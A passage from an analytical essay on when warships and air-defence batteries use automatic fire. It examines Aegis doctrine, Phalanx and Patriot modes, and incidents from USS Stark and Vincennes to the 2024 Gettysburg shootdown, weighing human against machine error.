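| Causation | Using the weapon as a tool to break the law of war | Unlikely, since the captain meant to stop missiles |
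| Dereliction of duty | Failing, willfully or through neglect, to do what the post requires | Possible if the captain skipped the tests or ignored a known IFF fault |
| Negligent homicide | Causing a death through simple carelessness | Possible, but courts have wanted proof of what the captain knew |

The military punishes deaths from simple carelessness more readily than civilian courts do, because its people handle dangerous equipment. But its courts have been cautious about convicting superiors for a subordinate's negligence. In a 1953 case that Pyle cites, a driver's negligence killed six soldiers. An Army review board overturned the conviction of the senior passenger because a commander was guilty only if he actually knew of the subordinate's criminal negligence. By that standard, a captain who did not know that the IFF had failed would probably escape conviction. Pyle concedes that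 the Navy has had little success prosecuting captains for what their crews did.

Captains are more likely to lose their careers. TWZ reports that investigators in the Gettysburg case blamed the captain partly because he could have understood and reduced the ship's deficiencies. That test is stricter than one based only on what a captain knew, since it also covers what he could have found out. The Navy replaced him a little over a month after the shootdown, but withheld the names of those it held responsible and any punishments it gave them.

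Pyle suggests that a commander might share responsibility, or bear less of it, if a superior insisted on using an autonomous machine against the commander's advice. Pyle would also not hold captains liable for predictable mistakes that fall within risks society has accepted. Neither idea would help much in the fighter example unless someone had stated beforehand how many friendly aircraft the Navy was prepared to risk.

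A captain can also be at fault for leaving automatic fire off. Stark's captain had kept Phalanx out of automatic to protect harmless aircraft. After the gun failed to fire, an admiral gave him and the ship's TAO letters of reprimand, according to Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Both accepted accountability for the ship's "lack of readiness" and left the Navy. Pyle is therefore wrong to write that the Navy didn't punish Stark's captain, a claim Pyle also makes about the captain of USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Pyle worries that punishing captains for machines' mistakes would discourage them from using the machines.

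## How long do automatic modes stay on?

American captains normally sail with automatic missile fire off. Galluch, the Aegis training commander, told Scharre that a ship is "never driving around with any kind of weapons doctrine activated" unless the captain expects a fight. Without active doctrine, a ship cannot be in Semi-Auto, Auto SM or Auto-Special, so the usual peacetime setting is Manual. On deployments to the Persian Gulf, Galluch was comfortable going "for months at a time with no active doctrine", as long as the crew had tested doctrine statements ready to activate.

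This is one officer's account, but Montgomery also says that keeping a person in the loop is standard procedure. Neither says how many hours automatic modes stay on. No public data show how long any ship has spent in one.

Galluch said captains are "constantly balancing" their readiness to fire against the chance of firing by accident. That chance grows with every hour a statement stays active. In the invented Aegis example, a friendly fighter without a correct identity would match the statement about once every ten days if it were active day and night. The table applies that rate to a six-month deployment, assuming aircraft return at an even rate day and night.

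| When the statement is active | Total hours | Friendly fighters expected to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night for 180 days | 4,320 | 18 |
| One hour a day | 180 | 0.75 |
| Ten raids of 30 minutes each | 5 | 0.02 |

The benefit of waiting for a raid would be smaller than the table suggests, because aircraft are more likely to be out of place or wrongly labeled during a raid. Waiting also works only if the crew has warning. If a missile arrives during the other 4,315 hours, the crew has to engage it in Manual or activate the statement in time.

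### Weapons postures

A captain can raise the ship's readiness in steps between a quiet patrol and automatic fire, using the postures three, two, one and "tactical" in the battle orders. The Surface Warfare Officers School advises captains to base the settings for each posture on the local threat, current intelligence and their own ship's capabilities and limitations.

Another undated Navy training slide reads, "you cannot shoot any weapon from weapon posture 3, 2, or 1!" Operators must first move the system into a more tactical mode. A ship that follows this scheme therefore can't spend more hours in automatic mode than it spends beyond posture 1. The slides don't list settings for particular weapons, and today's scheme may differ.

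The school also notes that some captains tied their weapon settings to the threat warning instead of the posture. Whatever the scheme, everyone on watch has to know which level is in force. On USS Stark in 1987, the tactical action officer and two others on watch believed the ship was in "Condition III White", while the captain believed it was in "Condition III Yellow", according to U.S. Navy investigators. Condition III puts about a third of the crew at battle stations, and yellow called for more readiness than white. The weapons control officer had not set up his console for yellow because he believed the ship was in white, according to the *Stark Report*, a 1988 U.S. Naval Institute analysis.

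### USS Stark, 1987

Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet antiship missiles at it. Iraq was at war with Iran, and the United States was neutral. This timeline combines the Navy's findings with the U.S. Naval Institute's figure for the launch distance.

| Time | The attack | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | The Mirage is 43 nautical miles away | A sailor asks to send a radio warning; the TAO says, "No, wait" |
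| 21:05 | The Mirage turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody in the CIC notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles | The TAO notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | The pilot fires the second missile | The crew sends two radio warnings; a technician goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | A fire-control radar locks onto the Mirage |

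Phalanx and one of Stark's two fire-control radars stayed in stand-by throughout. The decoy launchers were unarmed until the technician reached them, which took about 45 seconds, and nobody fired them. Stark also had Standard missiles and a 76 mm gun, but no officer ordered their use.

The TAO expected the Mirage to fly past and gave little thought to an attack. Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Still, Iraqi strike aircraft were a familiar sight. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they had flown about 330 missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships.

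The captain's orders did not require this much restraint. He told the Los Angeles Times that the rules treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly and let him fire only if they showed hostile intent. But the rules that the U.S. Navy quotes made him responsible for protecting the ship and included the sentence, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They also gave him a series of warnings to issue as an aircraft approached, which the crew started too late.

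The captain also said that the crew was switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. The investigators found that it never left stand-by. Their finding is more reliable because they questioned the watch team under formal, oath-like procedures, while the captain had been in his cabin until the impact.

The U.S. Naval Institute argues that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if Stark's crew had put it in automatic and turned the ship broadside to the attack. The missiles came from 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and Stark never changed course. The copy of the report that the Navy released in 2018 gives no official view on whether automatic mode would have saved the ship, because the Navy blacked out the investigating officer's opinions.

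The timing favored the gun. An Exocet flies at about 600 miles per hour (268 m/s), so if the gun's radar had picked up the first missile at 5.5 km, the gun would have had about 20 seconds before impact. The second missile was at least 5 km behind, so the gun could have finished with the first before engaging it.

The gun had intermittently failed one of its operating tests, and investigators later traced the fault to a wrongly connected wire in its elevation circuitry. The captain knew about the failures but did not formally report them. His combat systems officer had told him that the gun worked in "Battle Short", an override mode, and a replacement part was on order. The crew had not test-fired the gun since March 22, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area.

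The U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that Phalanx was out of action, but it reports that the gun's radar was searching in stand-by and that there was no sign it detected either missile. If that is right, switching the gun to automatic mode without turning the ship might have made no difference.

Stopping only one missile might not have saved many lives either. The U.S. Naval Institute blames the casualties on the second missile, which exploded. The U.S. Navy found that the first did more damage even though its warhead didn't explode, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship.

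Automatic mode is most valuable when nobody has noticed an attack, but then nobody will turn the ship to give the gun a clear shot. If the tactical action officer had noticed the Mirage's turn at 21:05, he would have had about four minutes to change course, arm the decoys and put Phalanx in either firing mode. The U.S. Naval Institute says he should have chosen automatic at that moment. The captain's fear of hitting harmless low-flying aircraft was a sensible reason not to leave the gun in automatic for a whole patrol, but a weak reason to avoid using it for four minutes when the only aircraft of concern was many miles outside the gun's range.

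Three days earlier, another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had briefly raised its readiness when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put a Standard missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned toward the ship. None of the crew's steps required automatic fire, and the crew could reverse them all once the aircraft left.

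The attack on Stark also made later crews quicker to fire. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the admiral who investigated, quoted by Montgomery, listed the memory of Stark among the pressures on the captain.

### INS Hanit, 2006

On July 14, 2006, during its war with Israel, Hezbollah fired two missiles from the Lebanese shore. One struck a merchant ship about 35 miles out, and the other hit the Israeli corvette Hanit about ten miles off the coast, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006). Four sailors died. Hanit carried 64 Barak missiles for shooting down antiship missiles, a Phalanx, decoys and jammers.

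Press reports of the Israeli military's inquiries give different reasons why the defenses were off. The day after the attack, Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that the ship had a system that could automatically intercept any approaching missile or aircraft, but that the navy had left it off because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Navy sources said they would have turned it on if they had known that Hezbollah had such missiles.

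The final report put more responsibility on one officer. Greenberg reported in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* that an officer had switched off some of the defenses about an hour before the attack without telling the captain. The Jerusalem Post identified the system as Barak. Defense News, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Don’t Blame the Ship*, said an electronic warfare officer had put the active defenses on standby. The crew had also failed to tell the captain about a fault in one of the main radars.

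Both explanations could be true, because an officer who knew the navy saw no missile threat might have considered the switch routine. But the later explanation deserves more weight, because investigators had months to question the crew. None of these reports gives the Phalanx's mode.

Ignorance of the threat also only partly excused the navy. Military intelligence said it had told the navy about the missiles in 2003, and on the morning of the attack an officer suggested that Hezbollah might have them. Senior officers on the ship dismissed the idea as "imaginary and groundless". According to Greenberg's *IDF source*, a senior official who had read the interim findings said the defenses should have been on regardless of what the navy believed.

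The Jerusalem Post reports that investigators thought Hanit should have been able to prevent the strike. The navy's commander disagreed, saying that two other ships had detected the missile but their crews mistook it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. He concluded that Hanit would have been hit even with everything switched on.

His reply assumes that a person has to recognize a missile before a weapon fires. An automatic system that engages anything fast and approaching might have stopped the missile without anyone recognizing it. But if crews on two ships could not tell the missile from a returning jet, such a system might have fired at real jets too. His evidence therefore supports the original decision to keep automatic fire off better than it supports the claim that automatic fire would have made no difference.

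The navy could also have kept Barak ready and let an officer decide whether to fire. A missile flying at 300 m/s takes about a minute to cover ten miles, so with a watch team expecting missiles, the officer could have spent 15 seconds deciding and still had time to fire. This would have required the crew to believe that such missiles might exist.

Stark's captain was wrong about the mode of his Phalanx, and Hanit's captain didn't know that his missile defense was off. According to Katz, in *Halutz won't oust Navy officers*, Israel's military chief reprimanded the officers involved but let them stay in the service, including the one who had switched off the missile defense.

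### Does the peacetime habit leave too little time?

Montgomery argues that the Navy's caution now puts its ships at risk. Montgomery stood watch on the bridge of an American carrier in the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian speedboats made threatening runs at the ships. The fleet's approach there from 2008 to 2011 was known as "disciplined restraint". Montgomery sees the same habit of holding fire in the South China Sea, where American destroyers sail close to Chinese bases armed with supersonic missiles.

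Montgomery argues that a crew used to approving every shot may have only seconds to act when a supersonic missile appears. Peacetime training also teaches sailors to trust human judgment over the machine, but in a war they may have to trust the machine to survive. Even if a crew can activate its doctrine in seconds, people who have never relied on automatic fire may hesitate to use it. This is plausible, though Montgomery supports it with interviews and historical cases rather than measurements of how crews behave.

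Montgomery acknowledges that leaving automatic fire on could start a fight. China might mistake an accidental launch near one of its bases for an attack on its sovereignty. When the destroyer USS William P. Lawrence sailed past Fiery Cross Reef in 2016, China sent three warships and two fighters. A ship that switched on automatic fire for such a passage would have it on as foreign aircraft approached.

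An accidental attack doesn't always lead to war. Iraq killed 37 Americans aboard the USS Stark and promptly apologized, although the United States then increased its naval presence in the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times. Scharre notes that countries have also shot down intruding drones without starting larger conflicts. But Iraq was nearly an American partner at the time, and the drones had usually entered undisputed airspace. Around a contested reef, each side would have more reason to think an accident was deliberate.

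Bradford Tousley, a Pentagon research official, told Scharre that physical distance gives people time to react. Even a very fast missile might need 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. That time helps commanders who are far apart and trying to stop a crisis from growing, but two ships within sight of each other have much less of it.

A captain can leave on a statement that covers very few tracks, an option that much of this dispute overlooks by treating automatic fire as either on or off. Montgomery's fictional missiles fly at three times the speed of sound, or about 1,000 m/s. A statement limited to inbound tracks faster than 800 m/s would exclude almost every aircraft, as well as the false returns at 780 knots (about 400 m/s) that a former destroyer captain described.

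A crew could keep that statement active for a whole passage with much less danger to pilots than the broad statement in the Aegis example. It would not cover subsonic missiles, but those usually leave a person time to decide. Two dangers would remain. A very fast false track could send a missile toward a Chinese base, and the crew would have to keep the Fire Inhibit Switch on green throughout.

### Months under attack in the Red Sea

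Galluch's approach depends on having some idea of when a fight is coming. From October 2023, American destroyers in the Red Sea faced possible attack every day for months, as the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, fired drones and missiles at ships.

USS Carney's first battle, on October 19, lasted ten hours. The crew shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles, according to the Navy article *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024). That averages one target every 32 minutes, which is slow enough for a crew to decide on each one individually, though some must have arrived closer together. Carney then spent much of the deployment on high alert and finished with 51 engagements.

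Ballistic missiles left the crew far less time. Commander Jeremy Robertson, Carney's captain, said the process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The crew had to determine whether the missile was coming toward them and whether they could reach it, then make sure nobody was on deck. His description suggests that people worked through each of those engagements. But he also spoke of needing complete confidence in the systems that make sure "the ship is protecting itself", which could describe either a crew approving shots or an automatic mode. He declined to discuss particular weapons, and neither article mentions a mode setting.

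The danger to people on deck probably limits how long a ship can leave automatic fire on, since a missile launch can injure anyone nearby. On October 19, a sailor below heard the order to clear the weather decks and, immediately afterward, missiles launching. If Auto-Special fires at a missile that has just appeared, nobody has time to give that order. A captain who leaves it on therefore probably has to keep sailors off the exposed decks, which is manageable for a few hours but much harder for months of maintenance and lookout duty.

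Limited ammunition is another reason to fire selectively. Robertson said the ship did not have an endless supply of missiles, so the crew learned to use the five-inch gun against targets that flew predictably. Under a broad automatic statement, the ship could fire a missile at a drone that the gun might have shot down. The crew could write the statement to exclude such drones, but only after learning how they behaved.

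If each of Carney's 51 engagements took 20 seconds, the crew spent 17 minutes on them in total, out of roughly 5,000 hours under threat. These figures are consistent with a captain who never used Auto-Special, one who activated it for a few minutes during raids, or one who left a narrow statement on for weeks. Robertson said that some days brought no activity, while on others the Houthis launched weapons that never reached the Red Sea. Such unpredictable timing makes it hard to confine automatic fire to short, predictable periods.

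Leaving an automatic mode on for the whole campaign would have put at risk the many friendly aircraft that flew through the same airspace as the attacking drones and missiles. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy jet for an antiship cruise missile, according to TWZ.

An American warship had its closest reported call of the campaign's first months at about 11:30 p.m. on January 30, 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an antiship cruise missile. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced the shootdown but did not name the weapon the ship used. Officials then said it was Phalanx, fired when the missile was about a mile away. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

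In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defense official confirmed that the ship had used Phalanx but would not say why its longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that the missile might have flown too low for the ship to detect early, or that the crew might have tried the five-inch gun and missed.

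Lendon calls Phalanx an automated system in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, but that describes what the system can do, not how Gravely's crew had set it. The missile's distance from the ship doesn't show whether the gun was in automatic or manual either. By the early gun's figures, its first rounds would meet a 300 m/s missile about 1.4 km from the ship in automatic, and at about 0.9 km in manual if the operator took two seconds to respond. Both distances are within a nautical mile.

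Unlike Stark's crew, Gravely's crew had the gun in a mode that could fire by the time the missile came into range. The officials did not say whether the crew had switched it to that mode a minute earlier or kept it there all night.

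## What went wrong in combat when the computer fired, and when people did?

Gravely's crew fired at the right target, but in four other episodes between 1988 and 2024, American forces fired on an airliner, four friendly jets and, by accident, a battleship. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fired one of these shots by itself, and a Phalanx gun probably fired another by itself. The captains of USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg ordered their ships to fire.

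### Missouri's chaff, 1991

Before dawn on February 25, 1991, Iraqi troops in Kuwait fired two Silkworm antiship missiles at a group of American and British warships. One soon crashed into the sea. The other flew toward the battleship USS Missouri at 605 knots (311 m/s) and 375 feet above the water, according to *USS Jarrett*, a Wikipedia article about a frigate in the group.

During Desert Storm, Missouri's crew switched its four Phalanx guns from stand-by to automatic, according to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. Stark's crew had failed to do this four years earlier. None of Missouri's Phalanx guns fired. Flares and chaff confused the guidance of the Iraqi Silkworm missile, which passed close behind the battleship before the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's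 *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

Jarrett was two to three miles from Missouri. According to the Wikipedia article, Jarrett's Phalanx was in "automatic target-acquisition mode" when it locked onto Missouri's chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the battleship but injured nobody. The mode's name could also describe AAW manual, in which the Phalanx finds its own targets but an operator fires. AAW automatic is more likely, because the article's account of the burst mentions no operator. Neither the article nor the Navy's short history explains why the gun locked onto the chaff.

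Missouri was at more than twice the gun's effective range of about 1.5 km. The gun was aiming at the chaff, and the battleship was in the path of the rounds. None of the tests Phalanx reportedly applies checks what is behind a target.

An operator who saw the mistake could have stopped the burst, but not the rounds already in flight. Judging by the land version's ammunition, the rounds probably took more than 3.69 seconds to reach Missouri. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, about the 1996 accident aboard the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri, says the early gun fired 50 rounds a second. If Jarrett's operator had waited to see where the first rounds landed, the gun could have fired more than 180 others in the meantime.

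The chaff deceived Jarrett's radar as well as the missile's. Because a captain can't write exceptions for a standalone Phalanx, ships sailing together would have to agree beforehand which of them will launch chaff and which will have a gun in automatic.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement, while in automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley writes that before the Iraq war, the Army expected crews to trust the system without question.

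The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and this allowed the battery to fire in self-defense. Both crew members died.

Hawley doesn't state which mode that battery was in. He blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and his account of what changed afterward implies that batteries had been using it. But a second lieutenant made the decision to fire, which fits semi-automatic mode at least as well, so it isn't clear that the Tornado shootdown was automatic. In either mode, the officer had little time to decide, and the computer had misclassified the aircraft. The Iron Dome commander whose battery fired at machine-gun bullets in 2018 was in a similar position.

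The second case is clearer. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley describes what happened next:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile.
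2. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it neared the predicted position. It found no ballistic missile there, but it did find a US Navy F/A-18, and it destroyed the jet and killed the pilot.

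According to Hawley, the tactical director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

Standby blocked firing on these launchers, as the red position of the Fire Inhibit Switch does on an Aegis ship. At Dahlgren, everyone in the room expected a missile to launch once the key turned green. In the Patriot battalion, the batteries were set to automatic, so an officer elsewhere who ordered the launchers made ready was in effect ordering them to fire. An Aegis officer could make the same mistake by turning the key as a precaution while an Auto-Special statement is active and a false track is on the screen.

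An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He has the better argument about the abort, because the display showed a ballistic missile and the crew had only seconds. The more serious error came earlier, when commanders added a safeguard without making sure that everyone who could release it knew what would happen if they did.

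The Army had also been warned about the risks of automation in air defense, in a paper Hawley wrote in 1992. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had instead reduced both the experience and the training of its Patriot crews.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

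On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. The captain of Vincennes thought it might be an attacking F-14 fighter and ordered his crew to shoot it down. All 290 people aboard died, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of American diplomats' recollections.

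The official account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe doesn't name the Aegis setting when he describes the decision, but he makes clear that a person gave the firing order. The captain had less than five minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding whether to fire. He wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles, to leave room for a second shot and to stay outside the range of an Iranian air-to-surface missile.

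The crew first labeled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", then relabeled it an F-14 because of an IFF reading. The aircraft replied in Mode III, as airliners do, but a console on Vincennes also showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The operator had set the console to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and had to move that setting by hand to follow the selected aircraft as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and Crowe thought the console might have picked up another aircraft's reply.

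The second error concerned altitude. The captain received correct range and altitude reports until 06:53:45 GMT, when the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. An officer then began reporting that it was descending, and three others on watch came to believe the same, although it was climbing. The captain gave the order to fire at 06:54:05. Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake", and the investigators never reconciled the reports with the recorded data.

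Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly throughout. Crowe found that the system had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. But the large display in front of the captain didn't show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and officers had to look back and forth between screens for vital data. Crowe recommended changes to address both problems.

He also concluded that neither error was decisive and that nobody aboard was culpable. In his view, the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label. A real attacker could reply in Mode III or not reply, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the remaining nine miles. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Secretary of Defense approved the findings and, in a memorandum accompanying the Department of Defense report,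 directed the regional commander to withdraw an administrative censure.

Each of Crowe's points is reasonable on its own, but the captain received the errors together. A descending F-14 seems far more threatening than a climbing aircraft that sends a civilian reply inside an air corridor. Crowe had also been misled. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

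### Would doctrine have held fire on the airliner?

Scharre argues that an Aegis doctrine statement carries out the captain's intentions. If so, a well-written one should have prevented the shootdown of Iran Air 655, because no captain intends to shoot down an airliner and the computer had the correct altitude, which the crew got wrong. The invented statement from the earlier Aegis example can be used to test this.

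| Condition | Iran Air 655 at about the time of firing |
|---|---|
| Not friendly or neutral | Labeled an F-14: met |
| Will pass within 3 km | Heading for the ship: met |
| At least 130 m/s | About 180 to 210 m/s: met |
| Below 1,000 m | About 4,000 m: **not met** |
| Within 25 km | About 17 km: met |
| Result | Ship holds fire |

Under the invented statement, Aegis would have held fire because of the airliner's altitude alone, whatever any officer reported aloud. That supports the claim, but the invented statement is for missiles that skim the sea. The captain of Vincennes was worried about a fighter, and a statement meant to stop fighters would need a much higher ceiling. If that ceiling were 6,000 m, the airliner would have met every condition.

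The crew might not have been able to fix this by exempting climbing aircraft, because Montgomery's list of conditions includes altitude but not whether it is rising or falling. An exemption for anything replying in Mode III would have protected the airliner, but an Iranian pilot could have used it too. Doctrine might have saved the flight, depending on which threats its writers had in mind, though the right statement is easy to write in hindsight.

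The crew can still shoot at a track that a statement doesn't apply to. With the invented statement active, Aegis would have done nothing about the airliner, and the captain would still have faced what he took for an F-14 ten miles away. To save the passengers, he would have had to treat the computer's inaction as a reason to doubt his own team. Automatic fire could have prevented this error only if the captain had relied on it alone, which no Aegis captain has reason to do against a single aircraft.

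A more modest use of automation would have helped more. The computer could have shown the word "ascending" beside the track on the large display, as Crowe suggested, and left the decision to the captain.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Gettysburg ran air defense for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group but had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. It rejoined them in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it lacked a refueling ship.

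On the evening of December 21, the carrier's jets struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes. According to the investigation, people across its watch team didn't understand when the jets would leave or how they would come back.

Nearly everything the crew could have used to tell whose aircraft they were seeing had a fault that night. The table is based on accounts in TWZ, Air Force Times and The Aviationist.

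| Source of information | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults: stale data, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that didn't match up with shared radar tracks |
| Link 16 | Degraded for weeks, and down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. |
| Gettysburg's main radar | Reduced coverage while the ship's helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| The E-2D radar aircraft overhead | Radar trouble |
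| The watch team | In the middle of a change of shift |

Mode 5 is the newer encrypted form of IFF that only friendly forces can answer. The watch team didn't know the IFF was failing. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so when two returning F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", they mistook the jets for antiship cruise missiles.

Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. The first jet's crew watched a missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet's crew lit their afterburners, and the other missile passed about 100 feet away. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but didn't fire at it.

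The strike group's lawyer was the first person aboard to notice something wrong, seeing friendly symbols at 11:25 on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people did call for a cease-fire but others ignored or didn't hear them.

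Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports a finding that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. That would have been hard, because the second missile launched roughly a minute after the first. The five-minute delay mattered more for the aircraft still in the air.

### The finding against the captain

Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. He had little awareness of the situation, and his team couldn't help him regain it. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but didn't speak up forcefully enough. The admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa accepted part of the blame because he had failed to assess the total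 risk building up in the strike group.

Public accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion in the group, and doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. The quotations from the investigation in TWZ are specific about the faults and deserve more weight. The faults explain why the jets appeared as "unknown", but not why the captain decided that unknown aircraft near a carrier must be missiles while its jets were returning.

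Neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts name the Aegis setting or the doctrine statements in force. The public version of the 152-page investigation is the most heavily redacted of the four reports the Navy released that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). All the accounts describe the captain deciding to engage, which fits any setting except Auto-Special but doesn't show whether an identification rule in the computer helped to label the jets.

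The captain of Gettysburg received a much harsher verdict than the captain of Vincennes, although nobody died in the Gettysburg incident. Crowe judged the captain of Vincennes by "what was in his mind at the time". The Gettysburg investigators applied a stricter test, based on what a captain could have found out. Under that test, the captain of Vincennes might have had to answer for his team's misreading of an altitude that the ship had recorded correctly. The two men also faced different pressures, since Vincennes was in a gunfight, the aircraft was minutes away, and there was no friendly flight plan to consult.

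### The same test for Gettysburg's jets

The jets that Gettysburg fired on closely resemble the friendly fighter in the Aegis example, which was returning to its carrier with no working IFF. The invented statement would very probably have applied to them too, because they were "unknown", close, and coming down to land. Firing on them automatically would have been as wrong as the captain's decision to fire.

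Aegis may already contain a safeguard against this. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO commentary on the shootdown, states that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile shot and that its missile system will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. If so, the system had received no valid answer from either jet when it fired. The safeguard relies on the same IFF equipment that was failing, so it offers the least protection during an IFF failure, when the crew most needs it.

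The narrower statement suggested earlier would have done better because it applied Auto-Special only to tracks below 50 m moving at 250 m/s or more, and a jet slowing to land on a carrier is unlikely to meet both conditions. As with Iran Air 655, though, the captain could still have ordered the shot himself.

Automatic fire under the broad statement might also have done more damage. Gettysburg's crew held fire on the third jet, for reasons the public accounts don't give. An active Auto-Special statement would have applied to that jet as it had to the first two. If aircraft with the same fault had kept arriving a minute apart, Gettysburg could have fired at five of them in the time the battle watch captain took to act, unless someone aboard turned the key.

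People can mishear a number or forget it under stress. The computer might have helped on Vincennes because it avoids those errors, but it has no such advantage when the record itself is wrong. On Gettysburg, the missing facts were in a flight schedule and known to people on the carrier, and only people could have supplied them in time.

### Automation behind a human order

Bode and Watts would object to sorting these cases by who gave the order, because they argue that automation also shapes the decisions people formally make. As machines take over more of the work, operators move from active control to passive supervision, with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". A person may still press the button, but by then a computer has found and labeled the target and set the pace.

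They say that to have meaningful control, a person must understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. The table applies these three requirements to the three cases where the record shows what people knew.

| What the person needs | Patriot and the F/A-18 | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| To understand the system | The tactical director didn't realize that readying a launcher would fire it | The IFF console was probably still set to the area around the airport | The watch team didn't know that the IFF was failing |
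| To understand the situation | The crew believed that a ballistic missile was coming | The crew believed that the airliner was descending | The crew believed that all friendly jets had landed |
| To be able to question the output | Seconds | Less than five minutes, during a gunfight | Enough time and information, according to investigators |

The argument fits the Patriot case best. A person gave an order there, but it didn't mean what that person thought, so the human decision was hardly a check. Hawley reached a similar conclusion from his own work, writing that a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a "de facto fully automated system", however many people are at its consoles.

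It also explains part of the Gettysburg case. A crew that trusts its IFF will read the seemingly neutral label "unknown" as "not one of ours". Investigators quoted by Air Force Times described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. But they also found that people had the time and information to prevent the shots. Human control was possible that night, even though it failed, so "meaningless" is too strong a word for it.

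Bode and Watts warn against trusting the machine too much, but that warning fits the Vincennes less well. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing while four people believed it was descending, so more trust in the data would have helped. Their best reply would be that the display was part of the machine, and that it had already shaped the captain's decision by making him rely on shouted reports.

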